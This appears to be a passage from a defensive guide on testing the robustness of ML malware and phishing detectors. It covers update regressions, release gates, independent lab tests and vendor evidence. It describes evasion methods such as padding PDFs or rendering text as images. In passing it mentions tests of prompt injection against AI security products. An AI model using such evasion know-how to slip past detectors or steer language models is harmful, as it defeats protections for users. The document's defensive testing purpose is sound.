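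Angioni and colleagues compared seven image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attack. Even when the new model was more robust on average than the one it replaced, roughly 2–6% of images were robustness negative flips. In one such update, positive-congruent training cut ordinary negative flips from 3.3% to 1.1%, but the attack's success rate rose from 41% to 84% and robustness negative flips rose from 5% to 40%. The training had used only unmodified images, so it did nothing to preserve the model's resistance to modified ones.

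Their alternative, robustness-congruent adversarial training, applies the penalty to attacked samples. It starts from a new model that is already more robust than the old one, which they call the source, and minimises

γ · L(y, f(x′)) + α · D(f(x′), f_source(x′)) + β · 1(old model correct on x′) · D(f(x′), f_old(x′))

where D is the same squared distance as before, the three weights add up to 1, and x′ is the modified sample that makes the total largest. The first term teaches the model to classify attacked samples correctly. The second keeps it close to the source, and the third keeps it close to the old model, but only on attacked samples that the old model got right.

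The method reduced robustness negative flips only slightly, from an average of about 4.9% to 4.7% across the ten updates that Angioni and colleagues selected for having the most flips. Ordinary flips fell by one point, and the attack's success rate rose by 0.3 points. The method did avoid the damage that positive-congruent training had done. Angioni and colleagues expect malware detectors to have the same problem with robustness flips, but they tested only images, where an attacker can make a tiny change to any pixel. For now, a vendor has better reason to measure robustness flips than to rely on a penalty to remove them.

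### REPLICANT over three years

McFadden and colleagues studied another way updates can undo robustness. They used their attack, REPLICANT, to harden Android malware detectors, then followed them through three years of new apps. In monthly learning, the detectors received labels each month for 400 apps they were uncertain about, as in the MalSets experiment.

| How the team maintained the detector | F1 without an attacker | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
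|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening or updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening at the start, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening at the start, then monthly learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly learning with new adversarial samples | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

All the figures are averages over the three years. Without updates, the hardened detector stayed robust but did much worse on ordinary malware. Monthly learning fixed its detection of ordinary malware but partly undid the hardening, raising white-box attack success from 0.1% to 19.4%. The 400 apps contained no samples from the attack, so the updates did not train the detector to keep resisting it.

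For the last row, the team ran one round of REPLICANT against the detector every month, using that month's malware, and added the evasive samples to the update. This limited attack success to 0.6% and lowered F1 by less than one point compared with ordinary monthly learning.

The low percentages understate how often an attacker who keeps learning would succeed. REPLICANT's attack strategies came from the start of the period, and nobody retrained them as the detectors changed. In the team's earlier experiment, a new white-box attacker trained against hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the fixed strategy here. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a vendor shouldn't read 0.6% as the success rate of an attacker next month. The comparison between 19.4% and 0.6% is more useful, because both detectors faced the same attack.

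A vendor can get this training material from the fresh-attack stage. The vendor also knows that these samples are labeled correctly, unlike files from outside feeds, which an attacker may have poisoned. But after training on these attacks, the vendor needs different fresh ones to test the model.

### One release of the attachment scanner

Suppose the vendor has 1,000 stored evasive PDFs. The current model catches 900 of them and the candidate catches 905. The two models have 860 catches and 55 misses in common. The candidate also catches 45 files that the current model misses, but it misses 40 that the current model catches.

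McNemar's test checks whether two models differ when both have judged the same samples. It ignores the files on which they agree. If the models are equally good overall, each of the 85 disagreements is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. With b newly missed files and c newly caught ones, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 45)² / 85 ≈ 0.29

This gives a p-value of about 0.59, so chance could easily produce a gap of five files. The vendor has no good evidence that the candidate is better or worse overall.

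The test doesn't show that the 40 flips are harmless. Two newly missed files and seven newly caught ones would also have raised the total by five. And the p-value says nothing about which attacks the flips involve, so the vendor splits the results by capability:

| What the attacker does | Stored samples | Caught before | Caught after | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds text or pages | 400 | 372 | 384 | 4 | 16 |
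| Alters a logo or shows wording as a picture | 200 | 184 | 160 | 26 | 2 |
| Removes wording or links that look suspicious | 200 | 168 | 178 | 5 | 15 |
| Has AI rewrite the PDF | 200 | 176 | 183 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 905 | 40 | 45 |

The candidate is better in three rows and much worse in the second. McNemar's test on that row gives χ² = (26 − 2)² / 28 ≈ 20.6, and the exact probability of such a lopsided split is about three in a million. Testing four rows separately increases the risk of a false alarm. If nothing had really changed, the chance of at least one row falling below the usual 5% level would be up to about 19%. That isn't enough to cast doubt on a result this extreme, though the result would be less convincing if all 26 files came from one campaign.

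An attacker who reads about the new version won't care that it is better at recognising padding. She can switch to pictures.

### Writing the release gate

A release gate is a rule that blocks or allows an update based on its test results. The vendor should write the rule before seeing those results, because when customers are waiting for the update, it is easy to find reasons why 26 missed files don't matter.

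The attachment scanner's gate uses the company's earlier categories. Tests of "must resist" capabilities can block a release, while tests of "measure and report" capabilities can only send it to a person. All the limits and results are invented.

| Check | Pass | Manual review | Block | This candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly missed stored samples, "must resist" | Up to 2% of those caught before | Over 2%, up to 5% | Over 5% | Added text 1.1%: pass. Pictures 14.1%: block |
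| Newly missed stored samples, "measure and report" | Up to 5% | Over 5% | Never | Removal 3.0%, AI rewriting 2.8%: pass |
| Success rate of fresh attacks, "must resist" | 95% interval entirely below 20% | Interval includes 20% | Interval entirely above 20% | Added text 7–16%: pass. Pictures 23–36%: block |
| Harmless files wrongly blocked | Up to 0.10% | Over 0.10%, up to 0.15% | Over 0.15% | 24 of 20,000, or 0.12%: review |
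| Suppliers' real invoices | None blocked | None | Any blocked | None blocked: pass |

The gate blocks the candidate because failing any one limit is enough. Each capability has its own limit, so a gain against padding can't offset a loss against pictures. The false-positive limit stops the vendor from reversing that loss by simply lowering the threshold.

Manual review is for results that a fixed rule handles badly, and it only adds delay if reviewers always approve. Here, a reviewer looks at the 24 harmless files and finds that nine are invoices from the same accounting program, which many customers use. She sends the candidate back even though 0.12% is within the review range. If the 24 files had been unrelated and rare, she might have approved that check. Either way, she should record her reason and the deadline for re-examining the problem.

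Blocking an update leaves customers with a model that is falling behind current attacks. REPLICANT's first two rows show how far a model can fall behind over three years, though a week's delay would matter much less. In an emergency, the vendor might release a narrow rule against the new attack while it repairs the model.

To repair this candidate, the engineers add new PDFs with altered logos and picture text to the training data. They leave out the 26 missed files so they can use them to test whether the model has learned anything general. Then they rerun the whole gate, since the new training may have made the model worse at something else.

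A gate for a language-model analyst has to allow for verdicts that vary from run to run. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes three results for such systems: pass, fail and inconclusive. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. Stopping once the evidence was clear enough reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. These covered online shopping, customer support and programming, so a security team would need to check the reduction on its own alerts. An inconclusive result should lead to more runs or a manual review, never to an automatic pass. The team should also repeat the test on a schedule, because the language model's supplier may change it without notice.

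### Keeping the tests useful

Every real bypass should become a test. For example, if a customer reports a malicious PDF that got through because its text was an image, the vendor stores the file, links it to the matching entry in the capability list, and makes fifty variants with different wording, fonts and layouts. If no entry matches, the vendor adds one. The variants matter more than the original because the vendor could quickly block the original with a signature for that one file.

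Without some pruning, the collection fills up with near-copies of the same few attacks, which then make up most of the total. A test is stale if the product no longer accepts its file format, or if the malicious file no longer works in any program that customers still run. Age alone isn't a good reason to delete a test, because attackers reuse old methods. A sample that every version has caught for two years can run quarterly instead of on every build.

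The vendor also needs a hidden test set, which the people who train the model never see. Another team runs it and returns only the success rate for each capability. Even these rates leak information about the set if developers request them too often. Suppose they try 20 candidates on 200 hidden files and each candidate truly catches 90% of such files. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will appear to catch about 94% by luck. The vendor should therefore use the hidden set to help decide whether to release a finished candidate, not to choose among 20, and the testers should replace part of it regularly.

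The collection is dangerous because it consists of malicious files that have evaded a security product at least once. The vendor should encrypt it, limit and log who can open it, and keep it on the closed test network. Real invoices may contain customers' private details, which the vendor can remove or replace before storing the files. The vendor also has to stop test machines from automatically sharing samples with outside scanning services, because that could reveal the hidden set.

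Attack tools can also stop being maintained. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 public tools for testing the robustness of machine learning. On 21 January 2026, only five had received changes to their main code in the previous 180 days. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the last one had archived it. The paper estimated that half of such tools go inactive within about 41 months. Popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was still active. CleverHans, a well-known attack library, was inactive despite having more than 6,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

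An inactive tool may still work, but it can make the product look more robust than it is if it lacks newer attacks or if an update to the software it depends on has broken it. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording a tool's exact version, its maintenance status and the versions of the software around it. The vendor can also keep an old, weak model as a reference and attack it before every release. If an attack that normally evades this model 80% of the time drops to 10%, the tool has probably broken. When the vendor upgrades a tool, it should run the old and new versions against both the reference model and the current one, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the attack for a change in the scanner.

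## Reading independent product tests

Vendors usually keep the results of their release tests private, so a company choosing an attachment scanner will probably start with results that outside testers have published. Three designs are common:

- In a field-sample test, a laboratory collects malicious files and web pages that criminals are using and checks whether each product blocks them.
- In an emulated intrusion, testers act out a known group's methods on a practice network, often from the first phishing email to the theft of data.
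- In an evasion test, they modify malicious samples on purpose to see which products stop recognising them.

Commercial laboratories mostly run field-sample tests and emulated intrusions. Both can expose a poor product, but they rarely measure what an attacker could do after seeing her file blocked.

### The same threats for every product

SE Labs is the London laboratory that BlackBerry asked to check its fix for the Cylance bypass. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2025) covers seven products, each tested against the same 100 attacks. Seventy-five were public threats, which reached the test computers by email or from the websites where SE Labs had found them. The other 25 were targeted attacks, in which the testers attempted a complete break-in.

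| Product | Public threats stopped (of 75) | Targeted attacks stopped (of 25) | Total accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, CrowdStrike, ESET, Kaspersky, Sophos | 75 each | 25 each | 100% |
| Microsoft | 74 | 25 | 99% |
| Trellix | 75 | 21 | 97% |

Trellix failed to stop 16% of the targeted attacks and still got a rating of 97%. A product can earn up to 400 points for handling attacks and 640 for leaving legitimate software and websites alone, and every product earned all 640. All seven also received SE Labs' AAA award. For a buyer worried about targeted attacks, the counts are more useful than the rating, and SE Labs prints them so that readers can apply their own weights.

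A product that stops 25 attacks out of 25 could still miss up to about 11% of such attacks, at 95% confidence, by the earlier calculation for zero evasions. Vendors such as CrowdStrike advertise their 100% results from SE Labs, and buyers need to know the number of attacks to interpret them.

SE Labs creates some of its threats with free public hacking tools but writes no malware of its own, so it expects every well-known product to be able to do well. It also doesn't adapt the threats to each product. It argues that real attackers seldom need anything new. According to its *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026), recent targeted campaigns combined familiar tools, persuasive messages and ordinary system functions. This fits the earlier evidence that criminals prefer simple methods. But adding a page of text to a blocked PDF is also simple, and a test with a fixed set of threats can't measure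 how often that works.

AV-TEST, a German laboratory, publishes results for Windows products every two months. It has long scored them on protection, performance and usability. The protection score is based on malware that was new or widespread shortly before the test, so it shows how quickly a vendor catches up with current threats. AV-TEST uses the same collection for every product, so this test doesn't adapt samples either.

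AV-Comparatives, in Austria, runs two yearly tests of business products. Its *EDR Detection Validation Test 2026* (2026) explains that one measures how well products prevent attacks, and the other how well they detect attacks and show analysts what happened. In 2026, 11 of 14 products passed the prevention test, according to its *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). The year before, the Australian news agency AAP carried a list of the ten products that had passed, which did not name the two vendors that had failed. A buyer can't tell from such a list whether a missing product failed or never entered.

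Laboratories have a good reason to use identical threats, since a vendor could fairly complain if its product faced harder ones. But a laboratory could also make a fair comparison by testing every product with the same starting files, attack program and query budget, and letting the attack adapt to each product. It could then publish an attack success rate for each one. This would take much more work, and the laboratory would then hold a collection of working malware that evades its customers' products.

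### How a MITRE round works

MITRE, which maintains the ATLAS catalogue, also runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, the best-known product tests that use emulated intrusions. The yearly Enterprise round mainly tests endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which record activity on a company's computers and alert analysts to signs of an attack.

*MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (Trifiletti) describes the work behind a round of testing. Analysts choose real attackers and study their methods. A second team builds similar tools and uses them to break into a mock company network. Detection specialists then determine what a product should detect and what data it would need. Vendors enter voluntarily, and MITRE publishes the results without ranking the products.

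In its 2025 round, MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group, and included attacks on cloud services for the first time (MITRE, 2025). Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that some products raised a handful of alerts in each scenario and others raised hundreds. A separate set of seven tests measured whether products could block attacks. One of the seven contained only harmless activity, and three products blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another of the seven because it was too hard to tell the attacker's actions from an administrator's normal work.

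These results are useful to a company that wants to know what its analysts would see during a break-in. They're much less useful for judging the attachment scanner's model, because the attackers follow a script and MITRE doesn't measure how many modified files get past a detector.

### Why vendors left

*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the Enterprise round had 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, three of the best-known vendors, did not take part in the 2025 round.

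All three gave much the same reason, that they wanted to put their resources into their products. Microsoft announced its decision in June 2025, and the other two followed on 12 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) also quotes Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, who agreed that taking part requires a lot of staff time. He added that MITRE tries to make the test harder every year and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". MITRE had also let its yearly planning forum with vendors lapse.

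Igal Gofman is an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which took part in the evaluations in 2025. He called them "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily on publicity instead of better security.

### Claims of 100%

Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) compares MITRE's evaluations to an open-book exam, because MITRE announces the attackers beforehand and vendors can adjust their tools during the test. In 2023, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft claimed 100% by counting detections differently. In 2024, MITRE added more harmless activity to make the test realistic, and some vendors responded with settings that raised alerts for all kinds of harmless events. A real analyst team using those settings would soon stop reading the alerts.

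Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned buyers after that round not to trust claims of 100%. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) repeats her explanation that a vendor making such a claim is probably showing only the results that suit it, using settings no customer could tolerate, or treating the evaluation as a competition instead of a chance to improve. Several vendors advertised 100% in particular categories again in 2025.

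Techzine argues that the latest scores are too high for anyone to take the test seriously, since the average in 2025 was almost 100%. Clancy, by contrast, worried that the test had become too hard. Both could be right, because preparing for the test takes a lot of work that some vendors were no longer willing to do, and those that remained knew which attackers to prepare for. Their high average is therefore weak evidence about how their products would handle an unannounced attacker.

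The security company Field Effect (2026) says that it does not prepare in this way and enters without "artificial optimization or scenario-specific adjustments". In the same announcement, it advertises detections across 100% of the attack steps in 2024. A buyer could check the first claim by asking for the settings used in the evaluation and comparing them with the product's defaults.

### The 2026 round and a secret alternative

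MITRE was already planning an Enterprise round for 2026 when the 2025 results came out, and it promised to restart the vendor forum. In February 2026 it set up an advisory council for the ATT&CK programme. Field Effect announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations but didn't specify which round. No 2026 Enterprise results seem to be out yet, though MITRE didn't publish the 2025 results until 10 December.

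SE Labs has started a test called PIVOT to rival MITRE's evaluations. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined, and all five have taken part in MITRE's evaluations before. Testing began in July 2026, and Poireault expects results in January 2027. The results should distinguish a product that stopped an attack early from one that raised an alert and let the attacker continue.

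PIVOT partly solves the open-book problem because SE Labs doesn't disclose which groups it is imitating until testing is over, according to its *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*. A vendor can still prepare for well-known groups in general, but this is less objectionable because it would also help customers. Since every product faces the same attack scenarios, PIVOT won't show how a product handles an attacker who studies it and changes her files to evade it.

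### Testing with modified samples

Academic researchers have run most of the published evasion tests. *Static Malware Detection and Subterfuge* (2018), by William Fleshman and colleagues, was an early comparison of purely learned detectors with commercial antivirus products. The researchers modified known files and measured how much each tool's performance changed. The learned detectors could be more robust against modified malware, but the researchers thought they might be slower to adapt to very new attacks. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because many commercial products have since combined signatures with learned models.

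More recently, Scano and colleagues ran an equivalent test of modified Android malware on VirusTotal. VirusTotal runs scanning engines, though, so a complete product on a phone might have detected more of the malware by monitoring what the apps did.

Commercial testers have moved a little in this direction. Palo Alto Networks' *Reports, Test Results, Testimonials and More* describes an SE Labs certification for products that resist tampering, meaning direct attempts to disable or blind them. Tampering is a separate capability from evasion, since an attacker who can switch off the scanner doesn't need to fool its model. In March 2026, an industry group was considering benchmark samples for sandboxes, to exercise the features meant to defeat evasive malware (AMTSO newsletter, 2026).

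### What AMTSO compliance certifies

The members of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) include both security vendors and the laboratories that test their products. AMTSO has published guidance on testing since 2008 and maintains a Testing Protocol Standard that covers how testers and vendors deal with one another.

AMTSO's *Artifact Security Scam and Phishing Evaluation H1 2026* (2026) is a typical test record. It lists six vendors and shows that the tester, Artifact Security, gave notice on 12 December 2025 by publishing its test plan and writing to a contact list. AMTSO issues a compliance report for a test after a comment period. In June 2026, AMTSO (2026) announced compliance reports for tests by the laboratories AV-TEST and MRG Effitas.

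Compliance with the standard is evidence of a fair process, in which vendors knew about the test and could comment on it. It doesn't show that any product is good or that the attacks were strong. The laboratory SecureIQLab designed a 2026 test of AI security products to comply with the standard, but its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) states that the laboratory is "solely responsible" for the test plan's content. A laboratory could presumably comply while testing only unmodified malware, as long as it disclosed this in advance.

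### AMTSO's 2026 documents

AMTSO adopted guidelines for scam and phishing tests on 29 May 2026. AMTSO's *Scam and Phishing Testing Guidelines* (2026) consist mostly of things that testers "should" or "may" do:

- They should switch on all of a product's components, or explain why they left some off.
- They should check that a phishing site is working before they count a miss against a product.
- They should include legitimate sites and messages, and count false alarms in the score.
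- They may let vendors challenge results before publication. If a challenge succeeds, they should remove that test case from every product's results.
- They may create or modify test cases as well as collect real ones.

Under the last point, testers may run evasion tests but don't have to. In one suggested test, the tester sets up a new fake sign-in page and checks hourly for up to three days whether each product blocks it. In another, the tester puts a phishing page inside a harmless-looking one and may disguise its content further.

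These artificial pages can make a product look better or worse than it is. Many products rate a site partly by its reputation, and a newly created page has none. The tester can report the page to services that track bad sites, but AMTSO warns that this may not reflect real conditions.

In the suggested tests, the tester chooses the disguises beforehand and does not rework a page after a particular product blocks it. The closest they come to such reworking is a flood of login prompts, in which the tester adjusts the rate to the login provider's limits. Doing well in these tests is therefore more informative than doing well in a field-sample test, but less informative than withstanding an adaptive attack.

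AMTSO adopted two more documents on 2 September, both listed in its *Documents*. One gives guidelines for testing products that protect AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. The other updates AMTSO's framework for evaluating sandboxes, adding measures of how well a sandbox handles a language model when the model is the sample being analyzed. Both are guidance for testers, so a vendor can't cite them as evidence that its product is "AMTSO approved".

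### Who pays, and who helps design the test

Laboratories commonly earn money from the vendors they test, for example by charging for entry or for the use of an award logo, so they have a reason not to drive vendors away. But fees aren't the only source of pressure. MITRE, a non-profit that publishes every entrant's results, still lost almost two-thirds of its participants in two years. Any tester that depends on voluntary entry has to worry about making the test too hard or embarrassing for vendors.

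Vendors also help write the testing guidelines. Artifact Security contributed to the scam and phishing guidelines, and so did Gen Digital, F-Secure and McAfee, three of the six vendors in its test. The June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) also lists both vendors and laboratories, such as AV-TEST, as contributors. But AMTSO invited comments from outside experts and the public before adopting the final text.

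NSS Labs, another testing company, published two papers in March 2026 to help buyers evaluate AI security products. Its *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* warns that demonstrations often show only narrow successes. NSS Labs also developed a test for products that protect AI systems. The test covers prompt injection and evasion, among other things, and NSS Labs says it worked with "the major players" in that market to define the method. The company promises "truly independent third-party testing" and says it doesn't aim to declare winners.

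Vendors should have a say in product tests because they know their products and can spot mistakes. But they might leave out an attack that none of their products can stop, and buyers wouldn't notice because the omission wouldn't make any product look worse than the others. Publishing the test method helps only if someone outside the industry compares it with a list of what attackers can do.

Testers have answered some of these criticisms. SE Labs is giving the evidence from PIVOT to analysts at Gartner and Forrester before it publishes the results, so that buyers don't have to take its conclusions on trust. AV-Comparatives' *Why Transparent, Comparable, and Reliable Security Testing Matters* defends openly documented methods as an answer to marketing claims. MITRE publishes each product's detailed results and leaves buyers to judge them, though Forrester finds that many security teams struggle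 to interpret so much data. These measures make it easier to catch a tester who favours a vendor, but they don't add any attacks to the test.

The buyer of the attachment scanner can use the table below to match published tests to the capability list. None of these tests involves retraining a product's model on data from an attacker, so they can't show whether an outsider could make the scanner label a supplier's real invoices as malicious.

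| Kind of test | Examples | What the attacker does | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field samples | AV-TEST; SE Labs' public threats | Sends malware already in circulation, with whatever disguise criminals gave it | Changing a blocked file and trying again |
| Emulated intrusion | MITRE; AV-Comparatives' prevention test; PIVOT | Breaks in with known methods and moves through the network | Systematically padding or altering files to fool the model |
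| Simulated phishing | Suggested tests in AMTSO's guidelines | Uses a new site, or hides a phishing page inside a harmless one | Adjusting the page to each product's verdicts |
| Harmless activity | MITRE's false-positive test; SE Labs' legitimate files | Nothing; the test counts ordinary false alarms | Making the product block a chosen harmless file |
| Tampering | SE Labs' certification | Tries to disable or blind the product | Evading a product that is still running |
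| AI protection | NSS Labs | Adds text that tries to give a language model instructions | Evading the PDF model |
| Modified samples | Fleshman and colleagues; Scano and colleagues | Alters malware to evade detection | Changes outside the tester's set, and often the product's other layers |

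## Asking a vendor for evidence of robustness

Published tests cover few of the capabilities on the attachment scanner's list, so the company has to ask the vendor. Some answers take the vendor almost no work if it already tests its own releases. Others take weeks, which is reasonable to ask only before a large purchase. The table orders the evidence from least work to most.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead | What to ask next |
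|---|---|---|---|
| A capability list with exclusions | The vendor has decided which attacks the product should withstand | The vendor may have copied headings from a public taxonomy and tested none of them | Which entry did you add most recently, and why? |
| Success rates for each capability, with budgets, sample counts, dates and false positive rates | How one version did against one set of attacks | The vendor may have used a stricter setting than its customers do | How many harmless files did the product block at that setting? |
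| Regression results for recent updates | The vendor repeats its tests | The model may have trained on the stored samples | Which was the last update you held back? |
| An outside test under a confidentiality agreement | Somebody else got similar results | The vendor chose the tester, the scope and which report to show | May we ask the tester what you left out? |
| Records of past bypasses and repair times | How the vendor behaves after a failure | A bypass that nobody has repaired has no repair time, so it may be missing | Which ones are still open? |
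| A trial in the buyer's environment | How the product handles the buyer's own mail | The vendor's engineers may tune the product for the trial | Will we get the same settings after we buy? |

The capability list comes first because the later figures are hard to interpret without it. The company can send the vendor its own four "must resist" entries and ask which ones the vendor tests. It can also use the vendor's exclusions to plan its own tests. For example, if the vendor says it doesn't test attacks through its label feed, the company knows to keep running its suppliers' real invoices through every new version.

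Vendors need to report an attack's success rate together with the false positive rate from the same setting. Suppose the company receives 2,000 harmless attachments a day. At the default threshold, the scanner wrongly blocks two of them, and padding gets 17% of malicious PDFs through within fifty attempts. At a stricter threshold, padding gets only 6% through, but the scanner blocks 16 harmless attachments a day. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 6% and the two false alarms together, although no customer could get both because they come from different thresholds.

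For regression results, it helps to ask about updates that failed. If a vendor's release gate has never held back an update, its limits are probably too loose to catch anything, though its models might be excellent.

Asking a vendor for an outside report under a confidentiality agreement is normal. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (2025) examined 14 business security products and found that Broadcom, Cisco, Kaspersky and Microsoft would provide full outside security audit reports on request. Check Point and Webroot offered only summaries or attestations. Sophos published attestation letters on its website and gave more detail to customers who asked. These audits look for weaknesses in the vendors' software and infrastructure, so a clean audit doesn't show how often padded PDFs evade detection. But a vendor that already shares audit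 reports can share evasion test results in the same way.

Buyers usually can't look up repair times themselves. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce found no vendor that consistently published the average time between a vulnerability report and a patch. An average can also hide a very slow repair. If a vendor repaired five bypasses in 2, 3, 3, 4 and 90 days, the median is three days and the mean is just over 20, so the buyer should ask for the whole list. The buyer should also ask when the vendor started counting and what it counted as a repair. Cylance's three-day fix in 2019, for example, apparently left its home edition exposed.

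A buyer may learn more about how a vendor will behave over a three-year contract from a list of past bypasses than from a trial, which is more expensive and covers only one version for a few weeks.

### Demands that don't help

A vendor's promise that no bypass exists is worthless. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) states that complete security against adversaries will never be possible to assure. An honest vendor therefore has to refuse to make the promise, and a buyer who insists on it will rule out the honest vendors. The contract will probably contradict the promise anyway. For example, under CrowdStrike's terms and conditions as of July 2026, the customer agrees that the company doesn't guarantee to find all threats.

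A single robustness score is almost as bad. Rhode, whose guide belongs to the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a British reference work, compares such numbers to exam results. Nobody can tell from a mark of 95% whether a student is good at algebra or geometry, or how hard the exam was. Security products have a further problem because the attacker chooses the method. Suppose padding evades one scanner 5% of the time and picture text evades it 35% of the time, while each method evades a second scanner 20% of the time. Both scanners have an average evasion rate of 20%, but an attacker who knows which method works better will succeed 35% of the time against the first.

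A buyer can't use general security certificates to tell good detectors from bad ones. All 14 vendors in the Tyrol review had ISO/IEC 27001 certification for their managed data or cloud services, and all had SOC 2 Type II reports. ISO/IEC 27001 concerns how an organisation manages information security, while a SOC 2 Type II report presents an outside auditor's examination of a company's controls. A buyer should still check that a vendor has both and see what they cover.

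Buyers cannot reasonably demand the model's weights, its training data or the vendor's collection of working evasive files. Few could learn much from the weights. The training data may contain other customers' private documents, and the evasive files would be dangerous if they leaked.

### What a vendor can keep secret

A vendor may refuse to give even the success rates, arguing that they would help attackers. The NCSC partly supports this, warning that information about a model's performance, design and training data can help someone plan an attack. One of its examples is a model adapted from a public one, like the attachment scanner's. An attacker who knows the public model can build a better surrogate, so the scanner's vendor has good reason not to name that model in a brochure.

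Nobody outside the company can check a robustness figure that the vendor withholds, and secrecy protects sales of a weak product as much as it protects customers. The NCSC asks developers to weigh the risks of sharing information against the benefits, which include better security practice across the industry.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the two sides specify what they would disclose. An attacker who reads "Padding gets 7% of PDFs through" still doesn't know what text to add, and anyone with a mailbox behind the scanner could find out roughly the same rate. A full set of rates is more sensitive, because an attacker who gets only one attempt would know to use pictures if they work 29% of the time and padding works 7%. The files and attack programs behind those rates are more sensitive still, because an attacker could use them immediately.

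A vendor can therefore give different readers different amounts of detail:

- Anyone may see the capability list, the exclusions and an upper limit for each success rate.
- Serious buyers sign a confidentiality agreement and see the exact rates, sample counts and dates.
- An outside tester gets the files and attack programs and tells buyers what it found.
- Once the vendor has repaired a bypass and customers have the update, it publishes a description.

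When a vendor shares the second group with thousands of customers, some of it will eventually leak, and a criminal could pose as a buyer to get it. The second group should therefore contain nothing that would do serious damage if it leaked.

Spot checks let a buyer verify results without receiving any dangerous files. Suppose the vendor reports results for 200 numbered files. The buyer picks 30 numbers at random and watches over a shared screen while the vendor reruns those files through the same version of the product. If the vendor had misreported 20 of the 200 results, the buyer would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one of those 20. The check wouldn't reveal whether the vendor used a weak attack, so the buyer still has to ask how the vendor made the files.

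Rhode suggests asking for the hashes of the malware samples in the vendor's tests. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies a file without containing it. For known malware, the company can look up the hash in a public collection and see when the file first appeared, which shows whether it was newer than the model's training data. Files the vendor made itself won't be in a public collection, but the list still commits the vendor to one test set, so it can't drop the difficult files before next year's comparison without the company noticing.

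Cisco and Kaspersky disclose more than most vendors. According to the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce, they advertise centres where business customers can inspect source code and the rules the products use to detect threats. Microsoft has similar centres for government agencies. Buyers can't learn how often a trained model fails by reading source code, but these centres show that a vendor can let outsiders examine confidential material without handing it over. Vendors could also let buyers read evasion test results there.

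### Check the licence before testing

Some licences restrict the tests a buyer may run. CrowdStrike's terms forbid customers to conduct "any stress tests, competitive benchmarking or analysis" or to publish performance data, but let them compare the product with others for internal use. CrowdStrike's separate software terms of use contain a similar ban and exception.

It isn't obvious whether an evasion test counts as an internal comparison or a stress test. Sending the same padded PDFs through three products looks like a comparison, but sending one product thousands of modified files to find its limits looks more like a stress test. The terms also forbid using the product to develop malware, and a strict reading might cover repeatedly altering a malicious file until the product misses it. During an evaluation, only the customer's own employees may use the product, so the company couldn't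 simply hire a specialist to run the test.

Other vendors' terms will differ, although the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce found that all 14 products it reviewed had licences prohibiting reverse engineering. Getting written permission before the trial is sensible. The permission should specify the people involved, the kinds of modification, the dates and who may see the results.

A ban on publishing test results addresses vendors' reasonable concern about careless tests by inexperienced customers, but it also means that a hundred customers may each discover the same weakness and be unable to warn one another. One dispute over testing went to court in early 2017, when CrowdStrike sued the testing firm NSS Labs, according to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*.

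### Running a trial

The safety rules are the same as for the vendor's own tests: a closed network, lab machines, and a fake sign-in page that collects nothing. The buyer also has to consider what data the product sends to the vendor. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce had the products' network traffic recorded and found that some uploaded entire files, including harmless ones. If the buyer uses real invoices, it should first replace the names, account numbers and prices.

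Switching off uploads would solve the privacy problem, but it might also disable checks that run on the vendor's servers, making the trial unfair to the product. It's better to leave everything on and run the modified files last. The vendor may learn from them as soon as they arrive, so later results on the same files would look too good.

Rhode recommends several tests for products that buyers can't inspect. For the attachment scanner, they could look like this:

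1. Send the latest malicious files from the company's own mail. Public samples are a poor substitute, since a product can recognise well-known files from a list.
2. Send recent harmless attachments and count how many the scanner blocks.
3. Send damaged and meaningless files, to see whether the scanner blocks them, delivers them or stops working.
4. Keep one copy of the product without updates for a month and see how much worse it gets on new files.
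5. Modify malicious files that the scanner has blocked, and send them again.

Rhode points out that a poor result in any of these tests may not come from the model, because the product also contains rules written by people. In the fourth test, for example, the frozen copy receives neither new signatures nor new models. This matters little for a purchase, because the company is buying the whole product.

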